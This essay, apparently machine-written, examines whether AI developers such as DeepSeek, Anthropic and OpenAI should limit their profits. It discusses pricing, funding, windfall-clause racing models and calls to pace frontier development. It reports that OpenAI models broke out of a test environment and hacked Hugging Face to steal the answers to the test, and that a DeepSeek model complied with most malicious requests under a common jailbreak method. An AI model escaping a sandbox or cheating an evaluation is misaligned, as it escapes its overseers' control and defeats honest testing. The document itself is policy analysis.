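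Suppose a company needs both a stable team and enough chips to build AGI, and has a 60% chance of keeping the team and a 50% chance of getting the chips. If these are independent, it has a 30% chance of having both. Restraint might raise the chance of keeping the team to 80%, but lower earnings might reduce the chance of getting the chips. If that chance fell to 35%, the chance of having both would fall to 28%. If it fell only to 45%, the chance of having both would rise to 36%. Liang treats a shortage of chips as a delay and the loss of his team as fatal, so he would expect something closer to the 36% case. He may be right as long as export controls limit how many chips DeepSeek can buy with extra profit.

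Liang also told investors that many great companies had aims beyond profit and did better commercially because of them. That is probably true of some, but people remember the great companies and forget those with similar aims that went bankrupt. DeepSeek's success is only one case, and it has several other explanations, including a rich founder, unusually efficient models and good researchers.

His conclusion is most plausible for a company whose growth is limited more by chips it can't buy than by money, and whose researchers have strong views about openness. DeepSeek fits that description quite well, but OpenAI doesn't, since it could buy far more computing power if it had more money.

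### A virtue of necessity

Liang's philosophy also suited DeepSeek's circumstances, which is the best reason to doubt him. As kuber.studio argues, restraint is easy when a company is already constrained. Liang's hedge fund financed DeepSeek, so the company didn't need much revenue. Export controls limited its chips, so it couldn't have served many more customers. Making money from Chinese consumers would also have been hard. DeepSeek may have given up little through its restraint and only later described it as a principle.

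He was also talking to investors. A "reasonable profit" sounds disciplined to people who worry that a founder will waste their money, and a tenth of GDP is a huge amount of money.

The best reply is that DeepSeek behaved this way before it had outside investors to impress. In May 2023, before the company had released a model, Liang said in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that its goal was AGI and that it wouldn't rush into applications. In the July 2024 interview, he said that keeping a model closed gave only temporary protection and that DeepSeek's lasting value lay in its team. When R1 brought a surge of users in early 2025, the company made little effort to keep them or earn money from them. That February, it ran short of servers and stopped accepting API top-ups for almost three weeks rather than raise prices, though it did end a temporary discount on V3 as planned.

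kuber.studio mostly believes Liang, partly because of this record and partly because his answers on pricing, openness and research fitted together over four hours. The record is good evidence that he means what he says. It doesn't show how much DeepSeek gave up, because the hedge fund's money and the shortage of chips were there all along. A founder can sincerely believe in a strategy that his circumstances would have forced on him anyway.

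DeepSeek now has outside money, a growing staff and more customers than it can easily serve, so its choices are becoming better evidence of whether its restraint will last. It raised prices in August but has so far kept its permissive licence.

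## The case for earning more

DeepSeek raised its prices in August, and by September its sales were running at $1 billion a year, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Even its off-peak prices had more than doubled by then, so DeepSeek was probably selling fewer tokens and earning much more on each one. This is the best evidence so far that DeepSeek gave up profit at its old prices, at least in the short term.

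The jump also gives a rough idea of how much the low price had been costing DeepSeek, perhaps $500 million a year. People who think a developer should earn as much as it can would ask what the company could have done with that money.

### Paying for the next model

The most advanced models cost an enormous amount to train and run, and DeepSeek has far less money than the leading American developers. Its first round of outside funding raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) cites reports that the second raised about 105.5 billion yuan, although DeepSeek hasn't disclosed the amount. By these figures, the two rounds total about $23 billion.

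Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing, according to Mowshowitz. The listing raised another $119.5 billion, including a private placement and extra shares that were not in the $81.3 billion first reported (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (The Irish Times, *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026.

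The gap in sales is even wider. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026).

| | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About $23 billion, all in 2026 | About $260 billion since its founding |
| Revenue, annualised | $1 billion | $68 billion |
| Valuation | $92 billion | $1.5 trillion |
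| Computing power | About 20,000 high-end chips in May, by Liang's account | Agreements for up to 10 gigawatts with Amazon and Google |

Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports the agreements. If each of DeepSeek's 20,000 chips needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, together they draw about 28 megawatts. Ten gigawatts is more than 350 times as much, though much of that capacity is still to come.

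Liang told investors that resources were the only gap between DeepSeek and the American developers, according to Liu. Charging more would add relatively little to those resources, since the $500 million a year that DeepSeek may have given up is only about 3% of what its second funding round raised. For a developer of this size, investors' expectations matter far more than recent revenue.

Investors pay for profit they expect later, so a developer that promised to keep its profits low could lose much more in funding than in sales. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and gross margins of 40–50% to justify its earlier valuation of $965 billion, and that it would be worth 70–81% less if the margin fell below 35%. Selling a tenth of the company would raise $96.5 billion at the full valuation, but only about $24 billion if the valuation fell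 by 75%.

That is a serious problem for a company that actually prices near cost, but less so for DeepSeek, whose ten-month rule gives a gross margin of about 83%, far above PitchBook's threshold. The two figures may not include the same costs, but DeepSeek's pricing evidently leaves plenty for investors.

Investors don't seem to have been put off. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Liang had paused the second round, partly because online reports of what he had told investors in the first had frustrated him. When the round closed in October, it had raised nearly twice its original target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Investors valued DeepSeek at about 92 times its annualised revenue, compared with 22 times for Anthropic.

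Some investors may have expected Liang to become less restrained, especially after the August price increase. Others may not need DeepSeek to make much money. Tencent, Meituan, NetEase and China Mobile all took part in the round, and companies like these can gain from cheap AI in their own products even if their DeepSeek shares do badly. A restrained developer can probably raise a lot from its customers, but they seem unlikely to supply hundreds of billions of dollars.

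### Money or export controls?

DeepSeek's shortage of chips is weak evidence against its pricing, because American export controls would have kept it short of the best ones whatever it charged customers. The 50,000 GB300 chips that Liang said he couldn't buy would cost $3 billion at a hypothetical $60,000 each, including a share of the server. DeepSeek raised about five times that in its second round alone, so it has the money for them.

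DeepSeek can't simply buy Chinese chips instead. ChinaTalk reports from the leaked minutes that Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies. With more money, DeepSeek might have secured more chips, but another Chinese developer would then have received fewer.

The labelling of training data is a better test, since export controls don't cover it. In The Low Down's translation, Liang gave investors two different answers about it. He first said that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much high-quality labelling as the Americans, and that half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. Two questions later he said that the bottleneck was time and had little to do with capital. Both could be true if a lack of money had held DeepSeek back in earlier years but no longer did. In that case, its low prices or its long refusal to take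 outside money did slow its research.

Money may also become a tighter limit for DeepSeek. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) says the company will prioritise computing power when spending the new funds and is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. It cites an analyst who expects most leading Chinese models to reach 5–8 trillion parameters next year, while DeepSeek's current model has just over 2 trillion. If Chinese chips also become plentiful, DeepSeek will be able to use as much money as it can get.

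Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, and the listing brought in about $119.5 billion more. Its computing commitments total $895.4 billion, so it still needs roughly $645 billion from customers or new investors. Anthropic and OpenAI need high earnings to carry out their present plans, which makes the capital argument for earning more much stronger for them than for DeepSeek. The argument doesn't show that everyone else is better off if they earn more.

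### Who gets the chips when there aren't enough

DeepSeek has had several outages this year, which it blamed partly on a shortage of computing power. One on 22 July lasted about four hours, Yicai Global reports. A low price attracts more requests than the machines can handle, and who gets an answer then depends on something other than price.

Suppose a developer can handle 100 jobs an hour and customers have 200, half worth $10 each to them and half worth $4. At a price of $1, customers submit all 200. If the developer chooses among them at random, it completes 50 of each kind, with a total value of $700. At a price just over $4, customers submit only the $10 jobs, and the same machines produce $1,000 of value.

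A queue does no better than a lottery in this example. If everyone's time is equally valuable, the queue will grow until customers spend about $3 worth of time waiting for each job, and those with $4 jobs give up. The developer then serves all the $10 jobs, but the customers lose $300 worth of time.

| Price and method | Customers' gain | Developer's revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, lottery | $600 | $100 | $700 |
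| $1, queue | $600 | $100 | $700 |
| Just over $4 | $600 | $400 | $1,000 |
| Just under $10 | Almost nothing | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Customers as a group gain nothing from the $1 price, and nobody receives the $300 the developer gives up. A shortage is therefore about the worst time to price near cost, at least for a developer that wants to help its users.

The last row shows why this argument doesn't justify maximum profit. The developer could charge almost $10 and the machines would be used just as well, but customers would gain almost nothing. Avoiding waste only requires a price high enough to match demand to supply, and the price that maximises profit can be much higher.

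Willingness to pay is also an imperfect measure of need. A hedge fund may pay $10 to summarise a report it barely reads, while a student with $4 to spend gets more out of the same tokens. Customers with $4 jobs gain $150 in total under the lottery and nothing at the higher price. A developer that cares about these customers could reserve some capacity for students or charities and charge everyone else the full price.

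DeepSeek has used prices to manage demand. Chen reported in *AI by night* that in February 2025 the company offered discounts of up to 75% between 12.30am and 8.30am because daytime use was straining its servers. In July 2026 it began charging double from 9am to noon and from 2pm to 6pm.

Peak pricing doesn't have to raise total revenue. If customers use 60% of their tokens at peak times, DeepSeek could have charged about $1.09 per million output tokens at those times and $0.54 at others, and still averaged the old price of $0.87. That might have been enough to manage demand if its machines were overloaded only during office hours. If they were busy all day, DeepSeek also needed a higher average price, and could have kept to its ten-month rule only by giving the extra money back some other way.

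### Earn first, give later

A developer could also charge whatever customers will pay and leave its owners, donors or governments to do good with the proceeds. Milton Friedman made the best-known case for this division of labour in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). He argued that executives work for a company's owners, so an executive who gives up profit for a social cause is spending other people's money. He compared this to imposing a tax without a vote. Shareholders can decide for themselves whether to donate to the cause. Friedman still expected companies to obey the law, follow ethical custom and avoid deception.

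Friedman made an exception for proprietors, because they spend their own money. Liang was close to being a proprietor until this year. Outside investors from the second round now hold about 17% of DeepSeek, but they could all have read Liang's views on profit before investing. The same goes for anyone who buys shares in a public benefit corporation. Friedman's complaint is about executives who surprise their owners, so it has much less force when the owners have agreed.

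Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales found a more general gap in the argument in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). Shareholders often care about things besides money, and it may be cheaper for the company to act on those concerns than for the shareholders to do it afterwards. One of their examples is a retailer that sells high-capacity gun magazines. Its shareholders could take the profit and donate it to gun control, but if they are worried about mass shootings, they would probably achieve more by having the shop stop selling the magazines. Put simply, the company should act itself if

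profit it gives up < what its owners would have to spend later for the same result

A cash donation usually fails this test. Apart from tax differences, a gift of $100 million buys as many vaccines whether it comes from a company or its shareholders, so Friedman's advice is fine. A gift of computing is different because, at DeepSeek's gross margin of 83%, a developer spends about $17 to provide tokens that would cost a charity $100. The true cost is even lower if some machines are idle at night.

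Price cuts do surprisingly well. Suppose a service costs $2 per unit to provide, and customers would take 100 units if it were free and 10 fewer for each dollar charged. The most profitable price is then $6.

| Price | Units sold | Profit | Customers' gain per dollar of profit given up in this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 40 | $160 | |
| $5 | 50 | $150 | $4.50 |
| $3 | 70 | $70 | $1.50 |
| $2 | 80 | $0 | $1.07 |

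Cutting the price from $6 to $5 costs the company only $10, because the extra sales make up for most of the lower margin. Existing customers save $40 and new ones gain $5. Shareholders could hardly do as much for these people by taking the $10 as profit and giving it to them. The last cut, from $3 to $2, costs $70 and gives customers $75, so donating the $70 to people who need it more would probably do more good.

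The calculation favours modest restraint over pricing at cost, and it assumes the company has spare chips. Without them, a lower price just brings back the queue. The calculation also treats a dollar saved by a bank the same as a dollar saved by a student, and many of DeepSeek's paying customers are businesses.

An open release can pass the test by a wide margin. Suppose a model cost $200 million to train and publishing its weights would reduce the developer's profit by $20 million. If the developer keeps the weights private, a donor who wants an equally good open model might have to spend $200 million training another. Shareholders could get the original published later, but it might be obsolete by then. The benefit of release is much smaller if somebody else has already released something similar. The test can also favour keeping the weights private, because shareholders can't undo the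 harm by donating their dividends if criminals use the weights to shut down a hospital.

In *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole distinguish three reasons why a company might behave this way. It may be taking a longer view of its own profit. It may be doing good on behalf of investors, customers or staff who are willing to pay for it, which the paper calls delegated philanthropy. Or its managers may be pursuing their own causes at the owners' expense. Friedman's objection applies mainly to the third reason.

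Liang seems to have all three motives. He thinks restraint will help DeepSeek succeed, his researchers cheered when he cut a price, and he wants everyone to have cheap AI whether or not his investors want that too. As outsiders come to own more of DeepSeek, he will increasingly need their consent to act on that last motive.

Earning first also works only if somebody later gives the money away. OpenAI is the clearest example of a company built to do this. In Taylor's account, the better the company does, the more the foundation's stake is worth and the more the foundation can spend on charity. Most shareholders have not promised to give their gains away. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* (2026). They will presumably use any gains for their own businesses.

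Governments can tax profits even if no one chooses to give them away, but an American tax pays for what American voters want. A user in Nairobi benefits from a lower price immediately and may never benefit from the tax. If developers earn more now in order to give later, people outside the countries where developers and their shareholders live could easily pay more and get nothing back.

### Using success to shape the rules

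Anthropic's leaders also argue that earning money gives a developer influence. Dario Amodei said in a video for investors that the company had to deal with AI's risks "as we have a viable business at the same time". The idea is that governments are more likely to listen to a cautious developer, and rivals to copy it, if it has leading models and important customers.

The best evidence for this is the spread of safety frameworks, in which a developer says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the same month that 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. In 2025, about two years after Anthropic published its framework, it endorsed SB 53, a California law that turned this voluntary practice into a legal duty for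 large developers.

Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. The nonprofit evaluator now called METR helped develop the idea without having a product to sell, and the British government was asking companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Anthropic was also small, with annualised revenue of around $100 million at the end of 2023, a tenth of DeepSeek's today. A good model and a worked-out proposal seem to have mattered more than high revenue.

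DeepSeek has influenced the industry without earning much. Its price cuts forced much larger companies to lower their own prices, and Rai reports talk of a DeepSeek "death zone" in which more expensive or weaker models can't survive. It also helped make open weights normal among Chinese developers. Low prices and open models may be the quickest way for a small company to change what its rivals do, but they influence rivals' prices more than their safety testing, which customers don't see.

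Large sales don't guarantee influence over governments. Anthropic's sales didn't stop the Pentagon from declaring it a supply-chain risk, but they meant it could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms. Refusing would have been much harder for a company that depended on that one contract.

The usual objection is that earning money gradually becomes the purpose. OpenAI's removal of its cap on returns is the obvious example, but DeepMind may be more instructive. According to ChinaTalk's summary of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, Google's Larry Page told Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, that he could spend his best years raising money or use Google's and start on the real work at once. Hassabis chose Google. He later complained that he had become just another employee, and in August 2026 he resigned to work on drug discovery and the effects of AGI on society.

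Google's money helped pay for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. DeepMind might never have built it while still looking for its next investor. But Hassabis lost much of his say over what the company did next, and he had wanted the money partly to have that influence.

Anthropic's founders have kept their votes, so no parent company can overrule them in the same way, but their own plans could put pressure on them. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, that it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails, and that it won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. Each position is defensible, since a company that stopped alone might lose its influence and change little. Together, though, they give Anthropic a reason to put off every expensive use of that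 influence until it is further ahead.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown about twelvefold in a year. If commercial success brings influence, Anthropic should now be able to win far stronger rules than SB 53, which mostly required it to do things it was already doing. Those rules should include some that would cost it a great deal.

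## Does restraint slow the race or make AI safer?

Rules that would slow Anthropic's research would hurt the company most. They would restrain what its models can do, whereas a developer can restrain its profit without restraining its models' capabilities.

Liang limits DeepSeek's margins because he thinks that makes AGI more likely. The dangers of AGI never came up in his four hours with investors. According to ChinaTalk, he expects AI research to reach "self-iteration", after which AI systems would work out for themselves how to control robots. DeepSeek's relaxed working culture hardly suggests that it is racing, but a company that is behind has good reason to want the race to last longer.

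Keeping OpenAI's early promises could have meant giving up the lead in AI as well as money. Its 2018 charter said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and would help that project instead. Its 2019 terms allowed a merger for similar reasons, even if investors got nothing. OpenAI came closest to doing so in November 2023, when its board, having just removed Altman, reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger and Amodei declined.

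Low prices are no evidence that a developer is careful. A monopolist could do the opposite of DeepSeek, charging as much as customers would pay and testing each model for three years, which would leave its customers worse off but might make everyone safer. Low prices could still affect safety indirectly, by changing what developers gain from being first.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends that model.

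Several teams compete to build an AI powerful enough to transform society. Each has a capability, c, which is how fast it could go if it ignored safety. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest score wins:

score = c − s

A disaster leaves every team with nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1, and the others get something that depends on how much they mind losing. The model calls this enmity, e. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself. At 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The expected payoffs are

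winner: s

everyone else: (1 − e) × the winner's s

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. The leader can raise its own safety until those two amounts are equal, which happens at

s = Δ / e, or 1 if Δ is at least as large as e

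With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would cut that to 20%.

The table shows the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 23% | 12% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
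| 10 | 82% | 65% | 44% |

More teams, closer capabilities and fiercer rivalry all raise the risk. These directions are more useful than the numbers, which aren't forecasts because nobody knows how to measure enmity or how much a given amount of safety slows development.

More information can also raise the risk. With five teams and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 45% if everyone knows everyone's capability, but only 20% if nobody knows even their own. A team that can see it is slightly behind knows that a small cut in safety will win the race, while the same cut only slightly improves the chances of a team that doesn't know where it stands. When teams know only their own capabilities, the race is often safer than when everything is public, though not if enmity is low enough. This complicates the case for having developers publish more about their unreleased models, because the same disclosures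 that help regulators can show rivals how close they are.

Sharing the winner's gains reduces enmity between teams. A team that gets some of the benefit whoever wins has less to lose by coming second, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety.

### Adding a windfall clause

Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to this race. The developers first decide whether to join a clause under which the winner gives away a share, t, of its prize. They then choose how safe to be, as before. Their attitude to the donations is d, which works like enmity. If d is 0.2, a developer values a donated dollar at 80% of a dollar it won and kept. The payoffs become

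winner: [(1 − t) + t(1 − d)] × s

everyone else: [(1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − d)] × the winner's s

In the race with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, requiring the winner to give away half the prize lowers the value of winning from 1 to 0.9 and raises the value of losing from 0.5 to 0.65, provided there is no disaster. The runner-up then has half as much to gain by overtaking, so the leader can raise its safety from 40% to 72%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 even though it gives away half the prize, because disaster is much less likely.

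The rates that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed would have a far smaller effect. A 10% pledge, about what their example company would give away, raises safety in this race only from 40% to about 44%. It would be much harder to win support for rates high enough to change how a company races.

A company might also worry about promising to share while its rivals promise nothing. Bova and colleagues address this with an assurance contract, which takes effect only once every competitor has signed. Signing is then worthwhile if everyone is better off with the clause than without it.

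When developers don't yet know who is ahead, the strongest possible clause, which requires the winner to give away the whole prize, removes the advantage of winning and makes the race completely safe. With two developers and enmity of 0.5, each expects a payoff of about 0.58 of the prize's value without a clause, so both would sign if they valued a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. With five developers, each expects only 0.33, so they would sign if they valued a donated dollar at 33 cents or more, even if they would rather see a rival win than the money donated. Surprisingly, developers are more willing to give up the prize when the race is more dangerous.

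A clause that requires a larger donation can leave the leader better off than one that requires a smaller donation. If developers value a donated dollar at 40 cents, a leader with a lead of 0.2 gets 0.40 with no clause and slightly less, 0.39, if it gives away half. If it gives away 79%, the race becomes completely safe and the leader gets 0.53.

### When the leader learns that it is leading

Bova and colleagues also consider a clause that developers negotiate after learning each other's capabilities. The leader then needs to give away only enough to make the race safe. In the example, it gives away about 65% if it values a donated dollar at 80 cents. An acceptable clause always exists if developers value a donated dollar at 50 cents or more, unless the leader would have been completely safe anyway. They conclude that developers who signed early would rarely want to withdraw.

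That conclusion looks too strong. A leader might accept some new clause and still want to leave the one it has signed. In the paper's main example, the leader is far enough ahead to be completely safe without a clause 56% of the time with two developers, and 24% of the time with five. The clause only costs such a leader money, so it would leave if it could. In the model, the public would then lose the donations but not much safety, since a leader that far ahead has no reason to skimp on safety.

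The table applies the same arithmetic to a single company's pledge if it took effect without the others. It again uses a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.5, a pledge of half the prize and donations worth 80 cents on the dollar.

| Who pledges | Winner's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Runner-up only | 45% | 0.45 | 0.23 |
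| Leader only | 57% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Both | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |

A pledge by the leader alone achieves about half as much as a joint one, because it makes losing to the leader less bad for the runner-up. But it works only if the runner-up approves of where the money will go. If both companies valued a donated dollar at 40 cents, a lone pledge would reduce the leader's safety to 36% and leave the leader worse off. OpenAI's cap on returns was a lone pledge, and it evidently didn't reassure everyone, since Anthropic's founders left to start a competitor while it was in force.

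These results assume that there is one race with one winner, that safety work always slows development, and that a disaster hurts every developer equally. A company that expected other people to suffer most of the damage would take more risks than the model predicts. The results also assume that the winner can share the prize. A share of the profits would do little to calm a rival that wanted scientific glory or a government that wanted military superiority.

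The weakest assumption is that the winner keeps its promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a true windfall might have enough power to disrupt legal proceedings, but they argue that developers have a strong incentive to find a credible way to commit. Developers do have that incentive before the race, but the winner won't have the same incentive afterwards.

Other models are less encouraging. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, companies copy whichever competitor is doing best, and unsafe behaviour often spreads when nothing penalises it. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, developers divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidising a developer that is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually makes everyone safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat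 more worried often makes things worse. Higher profits for a careful developer work much like a subsidy, so the case for earning more in order to lead responsibly depends on the developer being much more careful than its rivals.

### Low prices and open weights pull both ways

Cheap, open models probably reduce enmity, because losing the race matters less to a developer that can use the winner's model for next to nothing. They also bring in more competitors, since start-ups can build on published weights. And they help followers catch up. In the racing model, two bitter rivals with an enmity of 1 face a 42% risk of disaster. If openness halved their enmity but attracted three more competitors, the risk would be 45%. If it also halved the spread of capabilities, the risk would be 67%.

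Today's low prices may not reduce the reward for building AGI at all. DeepSeek raised its prices in August with little warning, and a developer that built AGI first could keep the weights private and charge what it liked. Restraint would reduce the reward only if rivals believed the winner would remain restrained, and current prices don't guarantee that.

Low prices could also slow the race by leaving developers with less money for chips, though there is little sign of this so far. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion from its listing during a price war.

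Thin profits make safety work harder to afford. A safety programme costing $50 million a year would take 5% of DeepSeek's annualised revenue but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's. High revenue only makes the spending possible, though, and a profitable company in a close race may spend the money on chips instead.

Wider access helps people who defend computer systems as well as those who attack them. It also makes a coordinated slowdown harder, because nobody can recall published weights and anyone with enough chips can keep improving them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American developers and policymakers fear open models are putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any company or government. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic did not sign an industry letter supporting open weights in July 2026, although it said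 it had never advocated a ban.

### Are restrained developers safer?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on safety. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. DeepSeek, Meta, xAI and Zhipu got Ds, and Alibaba a D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

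The two developers with mission structures scored highest, and the one best known for low prices scored near the bottom. But Google DeepMind, part of an ordinary company, wasn't far behind the top two. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a careful developer that says little will score badly. The top three were also among the richest developers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a mission from the effect of money.

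Testing the models directly avoids the disclosure problem. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested alongside it. The center has an interest in American models looking good, but a gap that large is probably real. Those models are now old, and the test measured only resistance to misuse, which is one part of safety.

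OpenAI, a developer with a mission structure, had the worst public failure of 2026. In July it disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A developer that had weaker models, or looked less carefully for incidents, would have fewer to report.

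Resignations are just as hard to interpret. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. The resignation could mean that Anthropic had become reckless, or that it hires people who take the danger seriously enough to quit over it.

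None of this can show what the same developer would have done under a different structure. People who fear AI are more likely to found companies with safety missions, so those companies might have been more careful even under an ordinary charter. OpenAI can be compared with itself before and after it removed its cap on returns in 2025. It had its worst incident the next year, but its models had also become far more capable by then.

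### Pacing the frontier

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They worried that AI systems would soon do most of the work of building their successors, and that progress could outrun people's ability to control it.

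Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. According to a count reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's staff seem more worried, although signing is also easier when the chief executive has signed.

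The signatories seem to describe what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each company would rather slow down if the others did too. Axios instead calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do. An assurance game is easier to solve because it may be enough to let the companies check on one another, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would cheat on a slowdown unless someone punished them. Outside inspectors would therefore be more useful in an assurance game.

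Companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, though. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter them from cooperating on safety even when everyone would benefit. A joint promise to delay new models would look much like a cartel limiting supply. In June, OpenAI said that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

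### What Anthropic will do alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that a new version removed that commitment in the same month that Anthropic raised $30 billion. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In June, Anthropic said that it would be good for the world to have the option of a slowdown, but that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is", as quoted by Lawfare.

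Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Mowshowitz reads its October prospectus as taking the same position.

Five weeks later, Anthropic shifted its position slightly when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a legal speed limit on using AI to improve AI and announced some voluntary steps. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes two of them. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The 14-day wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90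 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this delay absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that runaway self-improvement might take six generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, but that overstates the delay because Anthropic can keep using its previous model for research during each wait. A 14-day wait sets research back by just over two days if the new model would speed it up by 20%, and by a week if the new model would double its speed.

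The six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice. Willison (2026) argues that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If a model normally leads for 26 weeks and a delay cuts that to 20, the developer loses 23% of its best time for sales. The loss is smaller if rivals don't use the extra weeks well, and while chips are scarce, Anthropic can use the idle ones to serve customers.

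Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have thought the measures too small to matter, or expected a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals as well. Either way, Anthropic can probably go further before its shareholders object.

OpenAI has also paused training without its rivals. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to stop for a time. A developer that has lost control of its own systems has a selfish reason to stop, whatever its rivals do, but that reason is weaker when the danger comes from the speed of the whole industry.

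Amodei answers that Anthropic's example changes what other companies do. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that this "race to the top" works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company can set an example from second place. He also thinks Anthropic's standards are too low to justify speeding up the field.

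Embedded evaluators offer some support for Amodei. Anthropic has begun working with them, and he says a White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry. But rivals can accept evaluators without slowing down much. They have far less reason to copy another developer's six-week delay, which gives them six weeks to catch up or pull further ahead.

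## Evidence from other industries

AI developers have not practised profit restraint long enough to show how it turns out. Companies in other industries have limited their prices or their owners' gains for decades, and economists have compared some of them with ordinary competitors. These comparisons are the best long-run evidence available, but they apply only loosely to AI, because none of these companies had to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing or plan for the risk of human extinction.

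### Foundation-owned companies

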